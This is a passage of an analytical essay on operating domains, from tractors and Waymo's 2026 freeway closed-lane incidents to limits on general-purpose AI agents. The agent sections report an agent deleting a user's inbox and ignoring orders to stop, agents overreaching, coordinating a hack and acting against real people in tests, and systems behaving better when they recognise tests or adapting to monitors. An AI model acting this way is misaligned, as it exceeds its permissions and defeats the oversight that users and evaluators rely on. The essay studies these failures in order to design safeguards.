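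The framework's worked example, an imaginary tractor that loosens soil after harvest, shows how quickly a generous domain shrinks. The first draft allows any field in Europe, day or night, as long as no rain or snow is falling. Test scenarios then expose the gaps:

- A field in the Alpine foothills leads to a slope limit of 10%.
- A winter scene shows that a ban on falling snow still permits snow on the ground, so the next draft excludes snow-covered and frozen soil.
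- Dense fog leads to a limit on visibility.
- Collecting data on every condition in Europe proves too complex, which restricts the tractor to Germany and to one implement.

One refinement in the draft excludes people two metres tall or more, because the software might take them for trees. This is a mistake, because the tractor cannot enforce the limit when the software fails to detect that a tall person is there. The makers would have to improve the detection or have someone keep people out of the field.

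A field that meets every operating limit in March may fail in July, when the crop is tall, and pass again after harvest. A farmer therefore has to check the conditions before each job, whereas a metro operator can expect a barrier to still be in place the day after inspecting it.

### Where the fallback is good and the sensing is hard

The successful machines act on few variables. The F-16 needs its motion, its position and a map, the pump needs mainly one measurement, and the train needs a speed and a distance. Each also has a fallback that engineers understood before they automated anything, and each can calculate when to begin it. Three seconds is enough for the F-16 because the manoeuvre is always the same and the sky above is nearly always empty.

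A system that lacks one of these advantages needs a different design. Small aeroplanes climb too poorly to rely on a pull-up in front of a mountain, so the open-source system also predicts a climbing turn to each side and waits to act until only one escape route is left. The insulin pump has a sound fallback but acts too slowly, so it still depends on its wearer. The tractor can stop in a few metres, but it has to recognise people among crops, dust and trees.

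Landing by camera poses the same sensing problem. Developers use a neural network to find the runway, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants that network's operating conditions specified. Dario and colleagues explain that EASA's definition of an ODD applies to the learned component itself as well as to the aircraft. Safety authorities also recommend collecting training data that represent that domain, and EASA stresses the need to detect inputs unlike those data. These demands are hard to meet because a limit on the aircraft's position or the weather cannot easily be converted into a limit on images. If a monitor rejects the network's output, an aircraft on approach can at least break off the landing and climb away, a manoeuvre every pilot practises, provided the rejection comes early enough and there is fuel for another attempt.

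## Widening the domain and what has gone wrong in doing so

A metro train always runs on the track it was built for, whereas robotaxi companies start with a domain too small to cover its costs and plan to expand it to new cities, faster roads or worse weather. With each expansion, the makers have to revisit decisions they had already settled.

### Adding a night service

The shuttle now stops running when the sun drops below 5°. Suppose its makers want to carry passengers after dark. They could proceed like this:

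1. Find what is new. More people on the streets are drunk or wear dark clothes, and tests show that the shuttle detects pedestrians from 20 metres instead of 30.
2. Revisit the objective. From 50 km/h the shuttle needs 21 metres to stop on a dry road, so the makers cap its speed at 40 km/h after dark. They also decide whether a 1.5-metre gap is still enough when the software locates cyclists less exactly.
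3. Recalibrate the monitors. The brightness check described earlier rejects images below 0.27, which would include almost everything a camera records at night.
4. Check the fallback. Lay-bys that are free by day may be full of parked cars, and drivers behind notice a stopped shuttle later.
5. Staff the new hours with remote assistants, a roadside crew and somebody to answer calls from the police.
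6. Test with a safety driver, and replay every intervention to find out what the shuttle would have done alone.
7. Release in stages, first to employees on one route, then to the public on that route, then across the town.
8. Fix in advance what will reverse the step.

The last item takes the most discipline, because once the service is running, someone will explain why each incident was exceptional. Suppose the makers tolerate one serious error per 100,000 km at night, and the first stage covers 50,000 km. They should expect half an error on average. If they are meeting their target, they will see two or more errors 9% of the time and three or more only 1.4% of the time. They might therefore agree to pause the service after two errors and withdraw it after three, or immediately if the shuttle injures anybody.

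If the first stage covers 50,000 km without an error, we can conclude by the 3/*n* rule only that errors are rarer than about one in 17,000 km. Confirming the target takes 300,000 km without an error.

Makers also need to retest the old domain, because the software that drives at night will probably also drive by day. Waymo's August 2025 software release changed how its vehicles behaved around school buses on streets where they already drove, and withdrawing from a new area would not have reversed the change.

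### Counting the combinations

The number of situations grows much faster than the list of conditions. *n* attributes with three values each, such as dry, wet and icy, have 3ⁿ combinations. They have only 9 × *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of values, since each pair of attributes has nine pairs of values.

| | 8 attributes | 10 attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Full combinations | 6,561 | 59,049 |
| Triples of values | 1,512 | 3,240 |
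| Pairs of values | 252 | 405 |

Nobody can stage 59,049 tests on a track, and even in a simulator each test has to be run in several variations. Covering every pair of values instead takes only about 15 well-chosen tests, because each test sets all ten attributes and so covers 45 of the 405 pairs. If any two of the listed values always cause a failure when they occur together, at least one of those tests will expose it.

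The night service shows what pairs can miss. These are the shuttle's stopping distances from 40 km/h:

| Conditions | Distance to stop | Distance at which it detects a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Wet 10% descent, by day | 21 m | 30 m |
| Dry 10% descent, at night | 16 m | 20 m |
| Wet level road, at night | 18 m | 20 m |
| Wet 10% descent, at night | 21 m | 20 m |

The shuttle can stop in time with any two of darkness, a wet road and a slope, but with all three it needs a metre more than it has. Fifteen tests can cover at most 1,800 of the 3,240 three-way combinations, so whether they include this one is partly luck. The makers would do better to add it by hand, because they know that darkness shortens the detection range and that water and slopes lengthen the stopping distance.

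Testing every pair of values can still miss faults. A single test will usually miss a fault that appears once in 100 runs. A failure may also lie between two of the three chosen values, or depend on the order of events, as when rain falls and then freezes. The school bus fault depended on an internal state of the software, which had classified its own vehicle as being in the way, and a list of road and weather conditions would not include that state.

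### How Waymo reached the freeway

California's three kinds of permit follow a similar sequence, and few companies get past the first. The California State Assembly counted 36 companies with a permit to test with a driver, six that had received one to test without a driver, and three that had received one to deploy without a driver. A company with a deployment permit that wants to operate under new conditions files what the California DMV calls an operational parameters amendment.

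On 21 November 2025 the California DMV enlarged the areas where Waymo could operate. Waymo had previously been limited to the San Francisco Peninsula and San Jose in the north and mainly to the city of Los Angeles in the south, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. In August 2026 the state's other regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, approved an updated passenger safety plan that covered both a larger territory and a new vehicle, the Ojai (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). Adding both at once is efficient, but makes it harder to tell which of them caused a later problem.

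Waymo also expanded onto freeways in stages. A Waymo spokesperson told Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, that the vehicles had driven on California highways for years before the company offered public rides there in November 2025. *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* reports that employees, journalists and other guests rode on freeways for more than a year, and that testing covered millions of miles on public roads, on closed courses and in simulation. Even then, Waymo offered freeway trips only to customers who had opted in, and only when the trip would save them substantial time, which could be as much as 50%. According to Police1, one early route ran 45 miles from central San Francisco to San Jose's airport.

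Waymo followed much of the procedure, and its vehicles still drove into closed lanes. One possible reason is that such entries are too rare per mile to show up reliably in a trial. If one happened every 500,000 freeway miles on average, a trial of that length would have a 37% chance of including none, while a fleet driving 250,000 freeway miles a week would have one about every two weeks. The real rate is unknown, because Waymo's recall filings do not give freeway mileage.

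### Closed lanes, April to November 2026

| Date in 2026 | What the vehicles did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Passed ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix, six times | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had better information on closures |
| 18 May | Seven drove between cones into closed lanes in the Bay Area | Waymo stopped its freeway service the next day |
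| June | No freeway service until the 25th | Waymo decided on a recall of 3,871 vehicles on the 8th and updated them from the 16th to the 29th |
| 1 October to 6 November | Entered closed lanes eight times | Waymo updated its software on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three entered a closure on US 101 near Burlingame | See below |
| About 10 November | One tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 | California barred Waymo from freeways on 11 November |
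| 19 November | No driverless freeway service in any market | Waymo filed two recalls covering 4,488 vehicles |

The rows up to June come from the amended filing for recall 26E035, which NHTSA dates 2 July. When Waymo first filed, on 17 June, it had not yet deployed a remedy, according to NHTSA. The 3,871 vehicles were those that could drive on freeways without a driver.

One of the seven vehicles in May seems to have had a passenger, Elliot Slade. In ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone*, Slade said that the car first tried to merge into other lanes, then went through the cones and "sped up straight away". A highway patrol car chased it and officers shouted for it to stop before it left the zone and took an exit. SFist (2026) quotes Slade as saying it swerved around large trucks. The filing confirms that vehicles drove between cones that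 day but does not describe the chase.

Press reports disagree about the dates of the Burlingame entries and the traffic break in November. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, puts the entries on 5 November and the traffic break on the 6th. If so, the entries came before Waymo's software update and are no evidence against it. But the filing for recall 26E086, as Rivers reports it, lists three entries on 9 November, and Rivers puts the traffic break a day after the entries. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, quotes the filing as saying that cones marked those lanes as closed. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on 17 November, places both events in the previous week, which also fits the later date. The update had therefore very probably been out for three days when it failed.

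### Where each method failed

In Phoenix, the domain limit failed. The construction zones were planned in advance, so with timely data Waymo could have used a map restriction to keep its vehicles off those ramps. The vehicles also drove past the closure signs, so their onboard systems did not compensate for the missing restriction.

According to the filing, the later entries happened because the software did not recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. The second cause is a fault in the objective, and it would explain how vehicles that avoid obstacles so well could drive into a work site. A cost function can score an empty closed lane as better than an open lane full of slow traffic. Koopman suspects something like this and mentions getting around backed-up traffic as a possible reason. The vehicles might have passed a test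 that combined freeways with cones, because the fault may need a third condition, such as a hazard in the open lane.

The fallback was also weak. In June, Waymo made its vehicles slow down when they detect that they may be in a construction zone, and improved how they respond to emergency vehicles there. By Slade's account, his car had done the opposite on both counts. Slowing down in this situation is a good rule because it helps even if the software never confirms the construction zone.

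Remote supervision could do little, because a vehicle sends no query about a construction zone it has not recognised. In May, the people who tried to stop the car were in a patrol car behind it. The June remedy enabled more remote assistance once a vehicle is inside such a zone, which may help to get the vehicle out but cannot keep it from entering.

The traffic break was a different problem. Hogan explains that police cars zigzag slowly across all lanes with their lights on, holding everyone back so that crews can clear the road ahead. No map can contain a limit that moves down the freeway with a police car, so the software would have to recognise the manoeuvre and give it priority over making progress. Hogan, who had never heard of a traffic break before moving to California, stayed behind the police.

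### When should the fleet have stopped?

At least 24 entries appear in the two filings, and 15 of them fell on three days: five on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 9 November. If each day's entries happened at the same site, and far enough apart in time, a rule that closed a stretch of road to the whole fleet after the first entry would have prevented up to 12 of the 15. An operator of thousands of cars can apply such a rule, unlike the makers of a single car, but only if the first vehicle, or somebody watching the fleet, notices the mistake.

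Waymo reversed its expansion quickly in the spring, restricting freeway driving when its safety committee took up the Phoenix events and again the day after the seven entries in May. In the autumn, it appears to have relied on an update and kept the service open through eight entries in five weeks, until the state intervened. If Waymo had set a number in advance that would trigger a withdrawal, it has not published it.

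Koopman had warned about this in June in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*. He wrote that Waymo had kept operating after quick fixes for problems with school buses, floods and construction zones, and had further incidents with all three. He also observed that each recall came only after prominent news coverage, though he conceded that the coverage may not have caused the recalls. More usefully, he argued that temporary restrictions are hard to get right because a company has to track hazards across its whole territory in real time. The entries of 9 November, which came after an update meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", support his argument.

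His criticism that Waymo should have acted on 11 April, after a single event, is harder to judge because the filing does not include the date Waymo learned of that event. A company that stopped its service after every isolated error would also rarely operate, so the severity of errors should count as well as their number. Driving at speed among road workers is severe enough that one confirmed case would justify closing at least the roads around planned works.

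### What withdrawal achieved

California's order of 11 November excludes freeways. Following it requires no real-time detection, because freeways, unlike roadworks that move every night, stay where the map shows them. Excluding a whole class of road is crude, but it works when the finer limit has failed twice. Waymo had responded to the April flood in much the same way.

Waymo went further than the order required. Claims Journal's *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (2026) reported on 18 November that the company had suspended freeway driving, and the pause also covered Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority. The same software drives in those three cities, the Bay Area and Los Angeles County, which were the only places where Waymo had offered freeway trips, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving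 cars* (2026).

Passengers can still travel on ordinary streets, though some trips will take up to twice as long. Workers in the closed lanes are safer immediately, and nobody has reported a collision or injury from vehicles entering those lanes.

But a withdrawal does not repair anything by itself, and by autumn the same type of failure had returned. After the May pause and the June remedy, the filings as reported list no entries until 1 October, about 14 weeks after service began to resume. The remedy may have worked on the situations that Waymo's engineers knew about, or the vehicles may at first have driven few freeway miles. Outsiders cannot tell which without mileage data.

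MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the state's restriction applies to Waymo's permits for deployment and driverless testing. Waymo plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car, which in effect returns it to step six. To have the restriction lifted, it must convince the DMV that its system reliably detects and responds to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Potter reports that the DMV has given no timetable. According to Rivers, Waymo still had no permanent remedy on 30 November. The freeways appear to have remained closed to it in early December.

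A pass mark would help both sides, because "reliably" could mean 100 encounters with closed lanes without an entry, or 10,000. By the 3/*n* rule, 100 encounters without an entry would still be consistent with a failure rate as high as one in 33, and a large fleet could meet that many closures in a short time.

The second recall filed on 19 November concerned junctions where people direct traffic by hand. Waymo could not realistically have withdrawn from these, because police can take over any junction at any time. According to Claims Journal, the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo vehicle had obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. The vehicle had evidently not treated the instruction as still in force. The software needs to keep obeying the last signal until the officer gives another one or somebody confirms that the officer has left, much as a driver would. Waymo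 had finished installing its fix on 6 November.

### Widen the roads first or remove the driver first?

Waymo first removes the driver in a small domain, then enlarges the domain. Tesla first sold a Level 2 system that works on most roads and had owners supervise it, then began removing the human supervisor in Austin. Each order has an advantage.

With Tesla's order, rare situations turn up early. Its customers have driven billions of miles with Full Self-Driving, in all kinds of towns and weather, and thousands of them must have passed closed freeway lanes. In most cases where the software headed for the cones, the driver would have taken over, and Tesla could have learned from the recording. Waymo also had test drivers on freeways, but far fewer than Tesla had customers.

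The drawback is that crashes with a driver present say little about what will happen without one. The driver catches most of the software's errors, and catches a smaller share as the errors become rarer and attention slackens. Suppose it goes like this:

| Dangerous software errors | Share the driver catches | Crashes with the driver | Crashes without the driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 10,000 miles | 99% | 1 per million miles | 1 per 10,000 miles |
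| 1 per 100,000 miles | 90% | 1 per million miles | 1 per 100,000 miles |
| 1 per million miles | 50% | 1 per 2 million miles | 1 per million miles |

Between the first two rows, the software becomes ten times as good but the crash rate stays the same. A company that removed the driver at that point because it had seen one crash per million miles would have ten times as many crashes as it expected. It has to judge the software by the driver's interventions, which is difficult with private owners because they also take over when they are impatient or want a different lane. The gaps NHTSA found in Tesla's crash data are another reason for caution.

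Waymo's order produces evidence about the system that will carry passengers. Its 82% reduction in injury crashes comes from vehicles with nobody at the wheel, and Tesla has published nothing comparable. Waymo also owns its vehicles, so it can withdraw them from every freeway within days, while Tesla has to reach millions of owners. The drawback is that each new type of road brings new hazards, and the public is the first to encounter any that the test drivers did not, with no driver to brake.

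In practice, the two companies' approaches have become more alike. Waymo puts specialists back in its cars before it opens a new kind of road. Tesla, despite its supervised miles across North America, began operating its service without an employee on board in one city, and launched the Cybercab there in small numbers. Wide supervised driving is the better way to discover what a domain contains. Waymo's approach gives stronger evidence for the decision to remove the driver, although the companies' sensors and software differ too much to tell from their records how much the order of widening the domain and removing the driver contributed.

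### Lorries on one road at a time

Driverless lorries begin with a domain that covers a long corridor. Aurora started hauling freight without a driver between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025, by day and in good weather. It added night driving that summer and a route between Fort Worth and El Paso in the autumn. Adding one condition or one road at a time makes new faults easier to trace. Because the lorries drive the same corridor repeatedly, the company can also inspect the route, learn its regular roadworks and choose places to pull over.

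Under California DMV rules, a route between depots, distribution centres and similar sites is "direct" if it follows a logical path without needless detours or stops.

The route is simple, but the high speeds offset that advantage. If a laden lorry brakes at 4 m/s² and a car at 7 m/s², the lorry needs 121 metres to stop from 105 km/h and the car needs 75. The lorry also meets the same closed lanes that Waymo's cars failed to handle, and it has many times their mass.

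Aurora also had to accept a new restriction within weeks of the launch. The lorry's manufacturer, PACCAR, asked for a person in the driver's seat, citing prototype parts in the vehicle rather than Aurora's software. Aurora agreed but said that this observer would not drive, so the person is neither a safety driver nor a passenger. The case shows that a supplier can narrow the terms of a service as effectively as a regulator can.

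By the end of October 2025, Aurora had driven about 100,000 miles without a human driving and reported no collisions caused by its system. By the 3/*n* rule, that record is compatible with a rate as high as one such collision every 33,000 miles. The record is too short to show that lorry operators have found a safer way to expand, and it mostly covers dry Texan motorways.

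## What carries over to general-purpose AI agents

Aurora could widen its lorries' domain one road or one condition at a time because it had a written list of where they could go. An AI agent that can use a computer for almost any task starts without such a list. A general-purpose model inside a machine that only drives is an intermediate case, and it already exists on the road.

### A general model in a narrow machine

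A vision-language model learns from images and text collected across the web, and can describe a picture or answer questions about it. *VLM-CASE* (2026) reviews how developers put such models into cars. Typically the model makes the high-level decisions and a conventional controller carries them out. In VLM-MPC, for example, the model sets the desired speed, the following distance and the weights in the controller's cost function. Vision-language-action models, such as the AutoVLA and Alpamayo-R1 networks described earlier, do the driving themselves.

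Developers want these models because their training covers things that nobody listed. A model trained on millions of captioned pictures could plausibly recognise that the cyclist on the van's doors is a photograph.

Putting such a model in the shuttle would not change its mass, its brakes or the streets it drives on. The model's only outputs would still be steering and speed. The map restriction, speed cap and weather hold would work as before because none of them depends on how the planner reaches its decisions. A separate component could still reject any path that breaks the RSS distance, and a simple braking controller could still take over.

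The model can still make unsound decisions within the bounded domain. According to *VLM-CASE*, none of the designs it reviews has a safety guarantee built into its structure. Some also let the model change the objective during a trip. Under the original objective, the shuttle would wait up to 30 seconds before squeezing past a cyclist. If a model halved the penalty for a narrow gap because the street looked quiet, the shuttle would wait up to only 15 seconds. The makers would need a fixed rule outside the model, such as discarding every path that leaves a cyclist less than a metre of space.

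Out-of-distribution detection also gets harder when a model is trained on the web, because snow and most other things found on a street will resemble its training data.

Language may be more useful for setting limits on a system than for planning its actions. *Vision and Language* (2026) tested vision-language methods in three driving case studies and found compelling safety benefits when people's written instructions constrained the planner. The instructions made the vehicle more cautious in ambiguous scenes.

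Researchers are also training vision-language-action models to stop. The method in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) first checks that holding still is an appropriate response, then trains the model on fallback actions together with its ordinary tasks. The check matters because a robot arm that freezes while pouring boiling water keeps pouring. But a learned stop is weaker than a Simplex controller in one respect, because the same network produces both the task actions and the stop, so an input that causes errors in the task may also prevent the stop.

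### Five assumptions and an office agent

Suppose the shuttle's operator gives an AI agent a computer account to answer passengers' emails, update the timetable, order spare parts and do whatever else comes up. The four methods rest on five assumptions, one for each method except tripwires, which need both a monitor that keeps working and a safe response.

| Assumption | The shuttle | The office agent |
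|---|---|---|
| Engineers can rank the aims in advance | Largely true, with tens or hundreds of rules | True of a few general priorities |
| Somebody can list the relevant conditions, and something can observe them | True of rain and roads, with gaps | True of tools and accounts, much less of purposes and consequences |
| A safe stopped state exists | Usually, at the kerb | Depends on what the agent has already done |
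| The system does not adapt to its monitor | True of rain and mud | Doubtful |
| A person can judge the case in time | Often not, because seconds count | There is often time, but the person may lack information or attention |

The operator can rank some aims the same way for every task, such as putting an order to stop above finishing the job. But the right way to resolve most conflicts depends on the task. If somebody asks the agent to free up disk space, last year's camera recordings may be clutter or evidence about a crash. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) includes this difficulty in its tests, where an action that is one agent's duty may be outside another agent's purpose, so a rule based only on the action cannot distinguish the two cases.

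An agent may also fail to follow a written priority. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. Her instruction was only another input to the model, whereas a speed cap works because separate software enforces it.

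### Writing an operating domain for an agent

Several proposals from 2026 borrow the ODD directly. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that most AI audits test a system's general properties without considering where people will use it. It calls for a new taxonomy because road layouts and rainfall don't help describe a chatbot's work, and says the taxonomy should cover the system's users.

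*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) formally defines an agent's "operational envelope," which includes the actions it may perform, the subjects it may reason about, the properties that must always hold, and the regulations that limit its decisions. A certificate ties the test evidence to one version of the agent, which would address Koopman's complaint about pooling miles from different software releases.

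In banking, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) defines an agent's domain by use case, data, customers, jurisdiction and the consequences of failure. It lists 52 use cases in nine lines of business and calls the list preliminary. An agent that meets a request outside its assessed domain should halt, refuse or pass it to somebody else. This resembles the shuttle's domain exit and has the same weakness, because the agent itself has to recognise that it has left its domain.

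Others have adapted automation levels to AI agents. In 2025 Feng and colleagues proposed a scale based on the user's role, from operating the agent to observing it. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adapts that scale and adds another for agency, the agent's capacity to act. Separating the two is sensible because an unsupervised agent that can only read a timetable is much less dangerous than a closely supervised one that can make payments.

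A list of permitted actions is easier to write than to apply. Yan built a tool that sits between an agent and its software, uses a language model to label what each program can do, and applies the user's rules to the labels. On 100 previously unseen programs, the tool matched human reviewers on the main type of action 90% of the time. When Yan simulated a ban on each type of action, the tool let through 14% of the programs it should have blocked. Sending doubtful cases to the user cut this to 11%, but raised needless interruptions from 4% to 7%. At these rates, if the office agent had 20 programs that could delete something, a ban on deleting would miss two or three of them.

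The order of actions matters too. The office agent may read passengers' home addresses, because it posts lost property back to them, and it may publish files, because it maintains the timetable. Doing one after the other could put the addresses online. As *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out, the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action. With 20 tools there are about 10 trillion possible sequences of ten steps, so nobody can review them one by one. The temporal logic used for school buses can rule out many at once:

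always (*the agent has read private data* → *it publishes nothing until a person clears it*)

A rule like this would cause many needless stops in a general-purpose agent but few in one that only handles lost property. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) therefore proposes symbolic guardrails (explicit rules that software can check) for domain-specific agents. Its definition of general-purpose agents includes those that can edit files, run commands and use the internet.

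### "Intended purpose" in European law

The EU's AI Act relies on a similar boundary. Among the systems it permits, the strictest duties apply to "high-risk" ones, and whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose. The Act defines this as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions, as stated in the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents.

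Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system's intended purpose includes high-risk uses if the company presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude those uses. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes the excluded use. This works like OpenODD's permissive mode, except that the guidelines give a company that wants lighter duties a reason to define a narrow domain and keep to it. The draft is not binding, and a narrow stated purpose, like a permit condition, does not physically prevent anyone from using the system outside it.

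The EU AI Act has no separate category for AI agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* states that the Act's existing definitions cover them, but describes the Commission's thinking as preliminary. The law firm Freshfields notes that under the draft guidelines, providers cannot avoid high-risk status by splitting one system into several cooperating parts.

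The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that supervisors be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, and stop it so that it comes "to a halt in a safe state". They must also remain aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. For remote biometric identification, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. This resembles the rule suggested earlier for letting a Waymo vehicle pass a school bus. The high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*.

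### Stopping halfway

Article 14 assumes that a safe state exists. If somebody presses the stop button after the office agent has deleted the old timetable but before it has uploaded the new one, passengers are left with no timetable. Stopping the agent also does not recall an email it has sent or cancel an order that a supplier has already shipped.

Following the Simplex idea, the operator can arrange the work so that every intermediate state is recoverable. The agent uploads the new timetable, checks it, switches the website over, and only then deletes the old timetable. To move files, the agent copies them, compares the copies with the originals, and deletes the originals last. Delaying outgoing email by ten minutes leaves time to stop a message before it is sent.

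Some actions cannot be undone. Once an agent has made passengers' addresses public, deleting the page does not make them private again, and an insulin pump cannot take back a dose. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that the agent show its plan first, ask for confirmation before an irreversible step, and let a person interrupt or take over. The first two measures help only if the person would reject a bad plan.

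### What people approve

Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 Americans who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as handling email and arranging a trip to the airport. The day's goals required 11 of these, and the other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, which Yan calls overreach. One group approved or rejected every action. For the second group, a language model let some actions through and referred the rest to the user. The third group first set standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and private data.

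| | Approve everything | Model screens first | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests shown per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach requests approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Overreach carried out in the end | 40% | 46% | 60% |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The middle column is the most useful for anyone designing a tripwire. The model referred all seven overreaching actions to the user. Seven of its ten referrals were real alarms, compared with 9% of the alarms from the shuttle's rain monitor. People still approved almost half of those seven actions. Lack of time doesn't explain this, since participants could take as long as they liked and those who approved everything spent about eight seconds on each decision.

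The standing rules did worst because people rarely used them to make decisions. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and then usually said yes. The 67% is partly a selection effect, because anyone who wrote "never" received no requests of that kind and was not counted. The 60% in the next row includes those people and is still the highest. The gap between standing rules and approving everything was statistically reliable, but the gap between standing rules and model screening was not after a correction for multiple comparisons.

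Some of this overreach was harmless. Nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which a person may welcome. Without that call, the approval rates are 32%, 40% and 61%. The remaining actions include reading private messages and permanently deleting an old work timesheet, which more than a third of each group approved. The participants knew that nothing real was at stake, so they may have been more careless than they would be with their own messages. On the other hand, the session lasted about 11 minutes, too short for fatigue to make them much more careless.

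Fatigue shows up in records of real use. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, including some of the same reports, the request did not show what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. A user shown such a request has less to judge by than the remote assistant in Austin, who had pictures of the school bus.

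Experts can also be inattentive supervisors. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several software practitioners admitted that they do not always read an agent's reasoning closely, and one often approved requests without much thought when "in a rush to deliver something". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites data from Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. That could be a sensible way to use limited attention, provided they interrupt at the right moments.

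Asking more questions can therefore make supervision worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a modelling study, compares a monitor that sends a person five actions a day to review with one that sends 500. Suppose one harmful action occurs each day. If the first monitor sends it for review 80% of the time, and the person reads the five requests carefully and rejects it 90% of the time, together they stop 72% of harmful actions. The second monitor sends every harmful action for review, but if its tired reviewer rejects only 20% of them, only 20% are stopped. Waymo's agents were similarly overloaded during the San Francisco power cut, although the requests there waited in a queue instead of being hastily approved.

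A better design asks a person for approval only when the agent is about to cross a boundary. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most of the 15 systems it examined ask about individual commands or calls. Others, including OpenAI's Codex, let the agent work freely in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, and ask only when an operation would reach outside it. Requests are then far less frequent, and each one marks a domain exit. Bainbridge's objection still applies when the agent knows more about the task than the person does.

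### When the system can adapt to its monitor

Bostrom's original tripwires were meant for a system that might try to evade them, and the threshold calculations for the shuttle leave out that possibility. If the average score of harmful actions fell to the threshold, a monitor that used to catch 99% of them would catch only half.

A model's scores can drift in this way without any plan to deceive. If developers retrain the model each time the monitor raises an alarm, the training favours any behaviour that doesn't trigger it, including harmful behaviour the monitor misses.

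After 10,000 test runs without a harmful action, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of about one in 3,300 on the rate of harmful actions per run, but only if the agent behaves the same way in tests as in use. If it recognises 90% of the tests and behaves better in them, only the other 1,000 runs show how it behaves in use, and the testers may not know which runs those are. The bound then rises to about one in 330.

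Recent evidence makes it hard to assume that a system is passive. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined an incident in which OpenAI agents spent several days coordinating a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), written for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported that many of the properties that allow AI agents to be monitored are weakening.

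### How narrow should an agent be?

The vehicle methods may carry over to general-purpose agents because an operator can narrow what an agent does. The operator can limit the agent's tools, data and time, and stop it when a predefined event occurs, such as a payment above £200, a tenth deleted file or an attempt to reach an unlisted website. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers this approach well suited to simple tasks done on a large scale, such as customer service and claims processing, but accepts that it makes the agent far less general.

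AISI has itself narrowed a domain in this way. In August it reported that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had gone beyond their task and acted against real people. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it paused its highest-risk tests, tightened control of internet access, added real-time monitoring and redesigned the tests. By 1 October it had resumed most of the work. Waymo had responded similarly to the April flood. Two months without another reported incident would not be enough to show that AISI's new limits are sufficient.

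The case against restricting general-purpose agents to a defined domain is that people want them for tasks nobody listed in advance. Each new tool widens the domain and multiplies the possible combinations of tools. Some of the most useful tools, such as email and payments, also take the actions that are hardest to undo. And a permission limit is only as reliable as the software enforcing it, in which an agent may be able to find flaws, a risk that a vehicle's map restriction doesn't face.

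The first case is stronger for the shuttle's operator. Most of its office work divides into three jobs, which it could give to separate agents. The agent that writes to passengers would have no access to the website, the one that maintains the timetable would never receive passengers' addresses, and the one that orders parts could pay only approved suppliers, up to a daily limit. These limits work whether or not anybody understands the models, and they leave people with far fewer requests to judge.

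The division fails if the agents can pass everything to one another. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* therefore counts messages between agents as part of the domain, and the operator would have to restrict those too. An unusual request, such as a journalist asking for a year of safety records, fits none of the three jobs and goes to a member of staff. If an operator wants an agent to handle such requests too, the operator has to give it access to most of the company's files and a way to send them out.
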